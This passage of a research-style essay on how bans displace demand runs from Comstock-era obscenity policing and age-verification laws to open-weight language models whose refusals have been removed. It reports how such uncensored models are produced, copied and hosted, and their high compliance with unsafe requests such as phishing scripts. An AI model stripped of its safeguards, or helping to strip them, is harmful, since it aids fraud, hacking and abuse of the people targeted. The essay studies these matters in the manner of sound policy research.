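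Inside Higher Ed reports that his main method was to order goods under a false name and prosecute the seller when they arrived. A postal dealer had only a letter to judge a customer by, whereas a London shopkeeper could study a stranger's face and offer him a songbook. A dealer who answered only people he knew lost the national market that had made the post attractive. Selling from another city no longer helped much either, because federal law applied in every state.

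Defendants disputed whether the Act covered sealed letters. In a case about contraceptives, a federal judge ruled that it did, because otherwise every dealer would send his goods in sealed letters. The judge was trying to prevent the kind of displacement that had weakened the city's prosecutions.

The Act reached well beyond the erotic trade. Andrew Wender Cohen's *Comstock, Reconstruction Politics, and Moral Surveillance* describes how Comstock moved from arresting vendors to prosecuting people for private letters, until courts and postmasters tried to restrain him. Artists and museum trustees changed their exhibition plans for fear of him, according to Commonplace's *Searching for Smut*.

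### What happened to the trade after 1873

Comstock and his supporters published large totals for what he had seized and destroyed:

| Occasion or period | Books | Pictures | Printing plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year with official powers | 13,000 lb (6.5 tons) | 200,000 | 14,000 lb |
| Meeting in Boston, March 1877 | 8 tons | – | – |
| Annual report of his society, 1901 | over 36 tons | – | – |
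| Publisher's notice for his biography, 1913 | over 43 tons | 2.5 million | 28,425 lb |

The last row comes from a notice for *Anthony Comstock, Fighter*, the authorised biography. In an interview the same year, quoted in American Heritage's *Paladin of Purity*, Comstock claimed to have destroyed 160 tons of obscene literature, nearly four times the total for books. He may have been counting other printed matter or exaggerating. Werbel's *Lust on Trial* puts the number of pictures, postcards and books at more than three million.

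If the totals are roughly right, in his first year Comstock seized about half of all the printing plates he would ever seize, but only 15% of the books and 8% of the pictures. Publishers needed plates to reprint books cheaply, and it seems nobody rebuilt such a large stock of them. But seizures depend on where an official looks, so we can't tell from these figures how much trade remained.

The penalties were lighter than Comstock's totals suggest. In his first year he sent forty people to prison for a combined 27 years, an average of about eight months each, the same as in Prichard's London figures. Werbel checked his public claims against his private arrest ledgers. According to Inside Higher Ed's report of her results, he won 76% of his cases in his most successful period, 1887 to 1891, but only 11% of defendants went to jail. In the last four years of his life he won 40%. London's Society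 for the Suppression of Vice had won about 97% of its cases.

But he could hurt a publisher without a conviction. In 1875 he arrested the editor Hugh McDermott for selling *The Little Red Lounge*, a comic poem about a preacher's alleged affair. McDermott had printed 12,000 copies and sold about 100. Three courts refused to take the case, but the seized stock was still destroyed, so almost all of the edition went unsold and McDermott lost a good deal of money.

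*Licentious Gotham* (Dennis, 2009) also covers the years after 1873. According to The Commercial Dispatch's summary of the book, Comstock drove out the established makers of well-bound fancy books, and newcomers took their place, selling small, disposable goods such as photographs, poems and playing cards. These goods were easier to hide and to post, and less of a loss if the police took them.

That shift had other causes too. London had no Comstock Act, but dealers there started selling photographs in the 1850s because photographs were cheap to make. In 1872, before the Act passed, Comstock reported that he had destroyed 5,500 playing cards that showed obscene pictures when held up to the light. The Act probably sped up the decline of the fancy book but did not create the trade in small goods.

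Historians have said much less about price. A shortage of fancy books should have made the remaining copies more expensive. A customer who bought a photograph instead might have paid less than before for something of lower quality.

Historians also disagree about how far Comstock succeeded. The Commercial Dispatch calls his early work "wildly effective". In Commonplace's *Counterproductions*, April Haynes writes that the presses never stopped, but adds that some readers may find Dennis too relaxed about the dangers of Comstock's campaign. In the NOTCHES interview *Lust on Trial* (2018), Werbel said that censorship can clean up public space for a time but provokes more resistance than compliance.

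Werbel judges the campaign largely by its long-term effect on American attitudes, and by that standard it failed. It was more successful at limiting open sale. A New York buyer could get *The Lustful Turk* from a pushcart in the 1860s, but New York's highest court did not declare *Fanny Hill* lawful until 1964.

The evidence from surviving copies is mixed. Werbel searched library catalogues for the titles in Comstock's ledgers and found at least one copy of almost every one. Dennis, who studied an earlier period, found that few of the erotic texts had survived, and she knows of no copy of *The Cabinet of Venus Unlocked*, one of the nine books of 1842. The ledgers include works such as an illustrated edition of Rabelais, which libraries had good reason to keep, while cheap erotica without a famous author was more easily lost.

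### Paris

French books and pictures made up a significant share of what Comstock pursued. By the end of the century Paris was the centre of a cross-border trade in pornographic books, many of them in English. France's press law of 29 July 1881 gave publishers considerable freedom, and its obscenity law of 2 August 1882 gave books special protection. Publishers could still be prosecuted for immorality, so those who produced the most explicit books hid their names.

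Charles Carrington, an Englishman born Paul Ferdinando, moved to Paris in 1895 and opened a bookshop. He published roughly 300 titles in English and French. He put his business name on some and issued others secretly, without depositing the copies that the law required with the state. According to Colligan's *A Publisher's Paradise*, his list included both Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and *Randiana*, a pornographic novel. Like the New York publishers who used separate imprints, he ran a respectable business alongside a riskier one.

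A British magistrate could order a search in Holywell Street but not in Paris, so British officials had to intercept Carrington's catalogues and books on the way to customers or persuade the French to act. Colligan traces how politicians and diplomats of both countries policed Paris editions of banned books. They did not end the trade, which she follows until 1960.

English law helped send some of this business abroad, since there was little other reason to print English erotica in Paris for readers in England. But Carrington arrived 38 years after the 1857 Act and 14 years after France freed its press, so the French reforms explain the timing better than any new pressure in London. Paris also had a large trade of its own, which had been growing since the start of the century. The Paris police increased their surveillance of that trade in 1855, well before English publishers began to arrive.

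Nobody can calculate how much of London's trade moved to Paris, because the clandestine publishers left no ordinary business archives, many used false names, and some moved again to find work or escape the police. Bibliographers have identified them from scattered clues, and many of the attributions are only probable. For customers in England, buying from Paris took longer than buying from a shop in Holywell Street, and the parcel might not arrive. Publishers were safer in Paris than in a London back room because the English police, who most wanted to raid them, had no power there.

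## Online bans where displacement has been measured

The best measurements of displacement come from the internet, particularly from recent laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Software can count visits to a blocked website and its rivals, whereas nobody counted sales of erotic books before and after a ban.

### Age checks in the United States

Louisiana's age-check law took effect in January 2023, and 24 more states had passed similar laws by May 2026. Most of these laws apply to sites where at least a third of the content is pornographic. The sites must verify that a visitor is 18 or over, for example from a government identity document. Pornhub, the largest such site, instead blocked all visitors, including adults, in nearly all of these states. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without checks. Their parent company is in the Czech Republic, so a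 state would find it hard to collect a fine, much as the English police could not raid Carrington's shop in Paris.

A Pornhub user in one of these states could switch to a rival site or use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer somewhere else, so that a person in Texas seems to be in a state without the law.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, looked for both responses in Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state from week to week. Using a synthetic control design, they drew on data from states that had no such law to estimate how many searches people in states with a law would have made without it. They tried the method on Louisiana, then registered their predictions before analysing the other states.

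| Search term | Change over the first three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| Porn | +4.3% |

The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same figures for the two sites and for VPNs. The direction of the changes is well established. The researchers repeated the analysis with different start dates, comparison states and models, and the resulting 3,200 estimates were consistent with the predictions.

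These figures cannot be turned into a displacement ratio. Google scores each search term from 0 to 100, where 100 is that term's own busiest week, so a point for Pornhub and a point for XVideos stand for different numbers of searches. Pornhub lost about 140 points in the first month and XVideos gained 137, but this does not show that almost everyone switched.

Suppose people in one state made 1,000 searches a week for Pornhub, and a 51% fall removed 510 of them. If they also made 1,000 a week for XVideos, a 48.1% rise would add 481, and the ratio of searches gained to searches lost would be 0.94. If they made only 300, the same rise would add about 144, and the ratio would be 0.28.

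VPNs can also distort the search data. Google works out a searcher's location from the internet connection, so it may count someone who searches for Pornhub through a VPN as being in another state. The data would then overstate the fall in searches in the first state. The rise in searches for VPNs is hard to interpret because a person may search for a VPN once and use it for years, or search out of curiosity and never install one.

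### A displacement ratio for Pornhub

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems by measuring the time people spent on each site. Their data came from Comscore, a market research firm that rewards volunteers for installing software that records their browsing. The software recorded visits whether or not a VPN was on, and Comscore knew where each volunteer lived. The study covered about 555,000 computers, phones and tablets between 2022 and 2024. It compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it had not, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to eight weeks after.

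Before the shutdowns, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most-used adult sites. About half of that time, 2.29 minutes, was on sites that never restricted access. The table shows what happened to the other 2.39 minutes.

| Time on sites that restricted access | Minutes a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on the same sites, probably through a VPN | 1.41 | 59% |
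| Moved to sites without checks | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

The displacement ratio depends on how VPN users are counted. If they count as displaced, because they had moved out of the law's reach, then 1.90 of the 2.39 minutes moved and D is about 0.8. If they count as having stayed, because they were still watching Pornhub, then the restrictions removed only 0.98 minutes, of which 0.49 reappeared elsewhere, and D is 0.5. Either way, total time on the 25 sites fell by about 10%.

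Almost all of the time that moved to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues had data on visits to more than 200,000 smaller adult sites but found no meaningful shift towards them. This is evidence against the idea that the laws drove adults to obscure and more dangerous sites. The fall in viewing also lasted for at least two months, with time on all adult sites down by 0.21 minutes a week in the first month and 0.50 in the second.

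The researchers inferred the VPN figure. They could not see whether a VPN was on, so they attributed all the time people still spent on restricted sites to VPNs. People must have spent some of that time reading Pornhub's notice about the shutdown, though the researchers think this was a small part.

The sample also consisted mostly of desktop and laptop computers, which made up 87% of the devices, whereas Pornhub says that about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The software did not record private browsing, which many people presumably use for pornography. Private browsing does not get around a block, so omitting it affects the totals more than the comparison between states, but people who browse privately may respond to a block differently from others.

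Most importantly, Comscore had no data on devices owned by children, whom the laws were meant to protect. The study offers two conflicting, indirect clues about them. People aged 18 to 24 gave up less of their viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave like young adults. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which may mean some children stopped watching.

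### The United Kingdom since July 2025

In Britain, a similar duty took effect in July 2025 for sites that host users' videos. The ten most popular pornography services all introduced age checks, so visitors had no equivalent of XVideos to turn to. Adults could also stay on their usual site if they were willing to pass a check, usually by letting software estimate their age from a photo of their face.

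A year later, *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by Ofcom, the country's communications regulator, estimated that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult services had fallen by roughly a third. Ofcom also tracked 58 services more closely. Traffic fell sharply at those that had introduced age checks in July 2025 and stayed broadly stable overall at those that never had. Ten of the 17 services without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

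If most of the lost visitors had moved to services without checks, those services should have grown much more than they did, unless the visitors scattered across sites outside the sample. But visitors may be moving gradually. Since January 2026, the number of services with checks among the 100 most popular has fallen steadily as services without checks have attracted more visitors.

The one-third drop in daily visitors could overstate or understate the drop in viewers. Ofcom's data came from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic, and the total counts a person again for each device and each site used that day. Someone who used to visit five sites a day, and now visits only one to avoid handing over personal data repeatedly, would count as one visitor instead of five while still watching pornography. Someone who tries ten sites in search of one without checks could count as ten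 visitors.

Similarweb also misses people whose VPN was already on when they started browsing. The American figures suggest this could greatly exaggerate a fall in use, since a measure that missed all VPN use would have shown time on the top 25 American sites falling by 41%, when it really fell by about 10%. Pornhub's claim to have lost 77% of its British visitors, reported in the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*, has the same weakness.

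VPN use rose after the duty took effect. The Independent reports that Britain had about 650,000 daily users beforehand, more than 1.4 million at the peak in mid-August 2025 and around 900,000 in November. But people also use VPNs for privacy or to watch foreign television, so not all of the extra 250,000 users in November were looking for pornography. In another Ofcom survey, a quarter of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% of children admitted using one to reach age-restricted content or features.

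Some of the fall was probably real. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of adults reported watching less pornography since the checks began. But people may understate a habit they find embarrassing, and the survey did not measure how much less they watched.

The best evidence on children is Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026), which recorded the browsing of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 54 of them visited a pornography service, and about half of them visited only services with age checks. Nearly two thirds of all visits lasted less than ten seconds, so many children probably saw an age check and left. But 26 children reached services without checks, and those services accounted for 28% of all visits.

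Ofcom had changed its method since an earlier round of the study, so it could compare only the five children who visited pornography services in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more services than before. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the first round and visited no other pornography service. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 services, including 25 minutes on one without age checks. The checks apparently led him to view more pornography in more places, but five children are too few to show how common this was.

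### When a banned community moves

An online community can move as a group because its organisers can tell members where to go. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) examines whether such a move makes a toxic community stronger or more radical. It covers two communities on the discussion site Reddit: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. When Reddit imposed sanctions on them, both set up their own websites and urged members to follow.

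The study examined each community's daily activity and the content of its posts, and tracked individual users' behavior before and after the move. One of its methods was regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden break in a trend on a particular date.

Both kinds of analysis are necessary because a group can become more extreme without any member changing. Suppose a community has 900 moderate members and 100 extreme members, and each member posts once a day. If 2% of the moderates' posts and 30% of the extremists' posts are abusive, the group produces 48 abusive posts a day, or 4.8% of the total. After a ban, 90 moderates and 80 extremists move to a new site and post as before. The group is now 83% smaller, and 15% of its posts are abusive. A visitor would find the new site much worse than the old one, even though the number of abusive posts has fallen to about 26 a day.

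Members may also become more abusive after the move, since the new site has fewer moderates to disagree with them and may have laxer rules. In the example, 28% of the posts by the 170 people who moved would have to be abusive for the total to return to 48 abusive posts a day. Researchers can tell whether this is happening only by tracking individual users, because a site-wide average also changes when people join or leave.

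Fewer people probably come across a separate website than a page on Reddit, and a group that cannot replace the members who leave will shrink. The smaller group may still do more harm than before if its remaining members act on what they read, and a count of posts would not show that harm.

### When few people want what is blocked

When few people try to get around a block, the block may be hard to beat, or they may have little interest in what is behind it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, separated these explanations with an experiment in China, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. They gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and tracked what they read for 18 months. The experiment included 1,400 students according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs,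 Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, and 1,800 according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the paper.

Free access alone did not lead the students to look for politically sensitive information. The firewall cannot have been the main obstacle, since the researchers had given them a way around it. Students who also received temporary encouragement to read such information did so, and continued after the encouragement ended. According to the American Economic Association, they became more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government. Yang concluded that "we have to carefully think about the demand for information too".

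The firewall therefore blocked little that these students would otherwise have read at the time, so low VPN use in such a case is poor evidence that the block is strong. But demand was weak partly because students did not know what they were missing, and years of censorship may have contributed to that ignorance.

Pornhub's users knew what they had lost, which may explain why so many of them got around the block. If so, banning something people already use should cause more displacement than banning something they have never seen. The two studies can't prove this, however, because they differ in too many other ways, including the country, the material and the penalties people might fear.

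### How often crime moves

Criminologists have tested for displacement far more often than internet researchers have. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations in which it could have. The opposite effect, called diffusion of benefit, appeared in 27%, where crime also fell in places or at times that the project had not targeted.

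The 26% is the share of observations that found any displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. If half of the prevented crimes had moved in each of those observations and none in the rest, the average displacement ratio would be 0.13. Diffusion, a fall in crime elsewhere, would lower the average further because it counts as negative displacement.

The reviews can include only projects whose evaluators looked for such effects. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a more recent review of studies published up to March 2021, notes that few evaluations focus on them. A project could therefore look successful if it moved crime to a district nobody was monitoring or into a different kind of offence.

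Diffusion may occur because offenders do not know where a project ends, so they also avoid the streets around it. Diffusion seems less likely online, where a visitor can tell within seconds whether a site checks ages. Seven of the 17 British services without age checks gained no visitors after July 2025, but sites lose visitors for many reasons, and a few of these may already have been losing popularity.

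## Open-weight models with their refusals removed

Visitors whom Pornhub turned away could go to a rival site without age checks. Similarly, people whose requests a hosted model refuses can turn to an open-weight model with its refusals removed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that the refusals could be removed from all of them. Three studies have counted these uncensored models, with totals in the thousands. None of the three followed people who had left a hosted model, so they are better evidence that uncensored models are available than that people have switched to them.

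### From producer to application

Altered models are easy to find. People get them, and the tools for making them, from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, where producers post openly and label their models so that others can find them. After lawmakers watched a demonstration in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that such software was available "on kind of the black market", but NPR, the American public radio network, points out in a report on WNYC's website that these sites are not black markets.

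The fullest account of the supply chain for these models is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the security research company 10a Labs published in September 2026. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026. A producer removes the refusals from an open-weight model released by a company such as Meta or Alibaba. A redistributor copies the altered model and compresses it so that it runs on an ordinary computer. An application developer then builds a chatbot or another program around it.

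The company found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. One producer raised that average, with about 1,800 copies of its 192 originals. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two copies each.

Many people produce uncensored models, but a few accounts make most of the copies. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one model. Three redistributors made 52% of the copies, and the largest made 36%. That account takes public requests, so its output partly reflects what users ask for. Another of the three had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, but only 364 of those were uncensored copies.

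Production became much easier in November 2025, when producers began using a tool that automates the work. They published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. By early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals, which would leave about 155 a month made in other ways, well above the old average. However, 10a Labs could not identify the method behind a fifth of all originals, and the tool may have produced some of those.

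Producers also have a wide choice of models to alter. In early 2024, 1% of new uncensored repositories (pages that hold a model's files) were based on Chinese models. That share rose to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since been about half. Most of the Chinese models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which producers seem to have chosen because it was popular and easy to get. If American companies stopped releasing open-weight models, producers could probably use Chinese ones instead.

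### Three ways of counting

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find uncensored models whose makers had not labelled them clearly. They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face and recorded which other models and datasets each one came from. A model trained on a collection of harmful text, for example, was probably uncensored even if its description did not say so. The researchers labelled 2,436 models from their descriptions and used these labelled models to train software that classified the rest.

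The software identified 11,598 models as uncensored. To check the results, the researchers gave 55 harmful requests to 84 of them and to 22 models with ordinary safeguards. The uncensored models answered without a refusal 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the models with safeguards. The researchers chose the 84 by drawing 12 models for each of four production methods and then adding the models those were made from, so the 84 were not a simple random sample.

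The other two studies relied more on keywords:

| Study | Data up to | What the researchers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models that software judged to lack safeguards | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories that an AI classifier linked to the removal of safeguards | 12,360 |

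These totals do not form a trend, because each study defined an uncensored model differently. The total from 10a Labs includes copies, merged models and 178 datasets. It also depends on a single pass by GPT-5, which rejected 30% of the search results as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The keywords in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included "roleplay", which could have matched models built for fiction or games.

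Lin and colleagues' definition has the largest effect on the download total. They counted any model without adequate safeguards, even if nobody had removed them. Their most-downloaded "uncensored" model, with almost 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general base model that other developers build on. It had no moderation to remove. Seven general models from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of all downloads in the study. The total would include a download by a student who wanted to learn how language models work.

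### What a download count measures

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 repositories of uncensored models. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. Uncensored models therefore made up a small share of Hugging Face downloads, though they were still downloaded many times.

The security company ThreatDown later counted 22 million downloads in 30 days across more than 6,000 models that their publishers had labelled as lacking safeguards. That is about half of the earlier all-time total. Interest has probably grown, but the two counts cover different sets of models, and repeated downloads by automated systems may inflate both.

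The studies disagree about how much the redistributors matter. According to 10a Labs, developers cannot practically use a model on a large scale until someone has compressed and copied it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The download figure seems too low, because the largest redistributor, which mainly posts compressed copies, alone had 21.5% of downloads. The study relied on labels to identify formats and counted unlabelled models as uncompressed, so it probably missed many compressed ones. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other sources.

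The number of altered models is also a flawed measure of displacement, because producers alter only models that refuse requests. If every open-weight developer stopped training models to refuse, the count of newly altered models would fall to zero, but people could still misuse the ordinary versions.

### What the altered models will answer

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also compared models before and after modification by testing 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. The altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. One unaltered model complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%.

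Compliance rose especially sharply for requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests involving prejudice or stereotypes, perhaps because the producers cared less about them. Model size made little difference, so someone with a modest computer could get a model that seldom refused.

A language model graded the responses, and its compliance judgments matched the author's in 99.7% of a sample of 300. But a response can comply and still be wrong or useless. Some requests were unsafe only under certain laws. One, included because of Chinese rules on political content, was for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty.

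All five unaltered models were open-weight, so the test does not compare the altered models with the hosted models a user might have switched from. Someone who switches may get more answers, but from a less capable model.

### What people build with them

10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. A classifier labelled 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It labelled the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each.

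Few of these projects seem to have attracted much interest. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow, and the 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each. People can use a program without starring it, but the low average suggests that many of the projects were personal experiments.

Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the code and instructions of 229 GitHub applications. They judged 14 (6%) malicious, all of them role-play or storytelling applications. Most of the others ran on the user's own computer and had benign purposes. Part of the gap between 6% and 25% must come from the definitions. Lin and colleagues classed erotic role-play as malicious, although it is legal for adults in many countries, and did not class any of the hacking tools on GitHub as malicious.

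They also looked for websites that offered uncensored models to the public. They began with 853 services from seven directories, narrowed these to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text, and could identify the models behind 65. Of those, 52 used at least one uncensored model. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered on 37 sites, and ten sites offered help with hacking or malicious code.

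Most of the 52 sites also offered models with ordinary safeguards, including some from OpenAI, so their customers had not necessarily given up mainstream models. They also had not necessarily moved to an unmonitored channel, since site operators can keep logs and ban users, although operators who sell uncensored chat have less reason to do so.

On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty promoted finished applications, and the other twelve explained how to build one. The listings show that some criminals were interested in these models, but not how many used them or what they had used before.

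### Did refusals elsewhere cause the growth?

GitHub users created about 30 applications a month with uncensored models in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. According to 10a Labs, growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared. If a shortage of uncensored models had been holding developers back, growth should have sped up after the tool appeared.

The acceleration coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use Dolphin, a family of uncensored models in Ollama's catalogue. Developers seem to have picked models that were easy to install. Some may have cared little about refusals, although 10a Labs treats the lack of safeguards as a deliberate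 choice in every case.

This explanation rests mostly on timing. 10a Labs did not compare these applications with similar ones built on ordinary open-weight models. If both kinds increased at the same rate, the growth may reflect only general enthusiasm for running AI at home.

Producers also apparently altered whichever models had just come out. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the number of altered models jumped after major open-weight releases in 2023, and that growth slowed in 2025, when there were fewer notable releases.

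No study links any of this growth to stricter refusals on hosted models. A researcher could look for a link by comparing the use of altered and unaltered versions of the same open-weight model before and after a large provider tightened its rules. If use of only the altered version jumped, that would suggest the stricter rules had driven users to it. If use of both rose together, easier installation would be a better explanation.

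Refusals do motivate some of the people who supply these models and tools. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool, told NPR, in a version of the same report carried by Michigan Public, that a few companies decide what is acceptable and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Some sellers also try to attract users whom other models have refused. The page *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, which advertises paid access to altered models, has search keywords aimed at people looking for an alternative after OpenAI's models or Claude refused a prompt. The seller evidently believes such customers exist, but the keywords don't show how many there are.

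One of the clearest cases of someone changing models because of safeguards involves a lawful user. In July 2026, Hugging Face was fending off an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Its defenders switched to a Chinese open-weight model after the safeguards on American models interfered with their work, as Fortune (2026) reported. The safeguards displaced defensive work that they were not meant to stop.

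### Venice and other commercial sellers

People can use an uncensored model without running it at home. Venice, a company that sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and audio, offers several uncensored ones alongside mainstream products such as Claude and Gemini. It commissioned the creator of Dolphin to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Venice reported that this version refused 2.2% of requests, but that is the company's own figure and is not comparable with the independent tests.

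Price is unlikely to put many people off. According to 10a Labs, Venice charged $0.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to its basic uncensored model, and $0.50 for a role-play version. Customers also don't have to buy a powerful computer or learn to install the software, which might otherwise deter casual users.

Redistributors posted 73 copies of Venice's model on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub repositories use either the model or Venice's paid service. At least one of these repositories is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Venice could close a customer's account but could not withdraw copies of the model that other people had already downloaded.

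Hosted uncensored models still seemed rare in October 2025, but other companies have since begun offering them. One service, advertised in AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router*, directs requests to altered models from several providers and compares their prices. The seller that advertises to users whom other models have refused promises to retain no data unless the customer chooses otherwise. If it keeps that promise, an investigator who arrived later would find no more than if the customer had run the model on a private computer.

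### What the hosts prohibit

Hugging Face does not ban uncensored models as such. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company prohibits content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. It also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that others will use their work to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove content and suspend accounts.

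GitHub also judges AI projects by their purpose, and bans those designed for or promoting child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. Its reviewers consider how a developer has configured and marketed a project, so they may allow a general chatbot that happens to use an uncensored model.

A rule about purpose is hard to apply to a model that will answer almost anything. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found in November that the same maker still had other altered models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. Several other accounts were openly offering models for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left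 the others.

If the rule depends on how a maker describes a model, the maker can often comply by changing the description. The rule may still have some effect, because a person searching for an attack tool would find fewer. The security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing altered models to everyone was a different matter. A host that removed altered models would mainly affect people without the skill or patience to make their own.

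Hugging Face may have done less about these models than Lin and colleagues report. They write that the site had flagged 1,916 of the models they studied, or 16.5%, as breaking its rules, but they were counting models labelled "Not For All Audiences". In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face describes this label as a way to help people avoid violent and sexual content they did not ask for. The label is a warning, and the company may have no objection to the models that carry it.

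### What happens after a removal

The Hugging Face account Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs study, disappeared after the company had collected the data. It had held 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them, but it argues that the removal did little to reduce availability because copies of the models persist elsewhere.

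That is plausible, but 10a Labs gives no count of how many survived. A proper check would require searching for another copy of the same model for each of the 936 files. Some models may have had dozens of copies and others none. Even where no compressed copy remained, another redistributor could have made a new one from the producer's original if that was still online.

The same uncertainty affects the company's suggestion that hosts could achieve more by acting against a few redistributors than against many producers. Three accounts make half the copies because they have automated the work, and it is not clear that others would find this hard to do. There were already about a thousand other redistributors, but no published study has measured whether they replaced Triangle104, a large account, after it was removed.

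In a similar case involving image models, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors, and deleted at least 50,000. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. About 10% of the deleted files reappeared on that one site, though others may have moved elsewhere. The displacement ratio for use could be much higher or lower than 0.1. For example, if users saved the most popular models first, that 10% might account for most of the images people had been making.

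Copies can also spread without any ban. Lin and colleagues found that 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, were available on at least one of five other hosting sites, mostly on two Chinese platforms, OpenCSG and ModelScope. Smaller sites often copy models from Hugging Face to make their catalogues more attractive, so perhaps few of these copies were attempts to escape moderation. The copies would still be available on those sites if Hugging Face changed its rules.

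Some enthusiasts are now saving copies of models in case the originals are taken down. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that uses BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another instead of from a central site. On 30 November 2026 the archive had 33 entries, of which 23 were models with their refusals removed. Members earn extra credit for sharing a model that no other member has. All the original repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day.

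The archive is tiny compared with Hugging Face, which has thousands of models, and new members need an invitation or an approved application. A larger project, Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, promises links that "can never be taken down". But a torrent remains available only while somebody keeps a copy online, and people may stop sharing an old model once a better one comes out.

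## Sexual chat and images: services that tightened and one that loosened

Sexual role-play was the most common service on the websites that Lin and colleagues found using uncensored models, so sexual material is a sensible place to look for people whom refusals have displaced. It is also the AI use closest in content to the books of Holywell Street. But it includes three kinds of material, with different harms and laws:

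- Fiction about invented adults is lawful in many countries. If a refusal sends its readers elsewhere, they may do no more harm there than before.
- Sexual images of real people, made without their consent, injure the people they show. A growing number of countries treat making or sharing them as a crime.
- Child sexual abuse material is a serious crime almost everywhere, and the large hosted services forbid it outright.

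### Chat services that changed their rules

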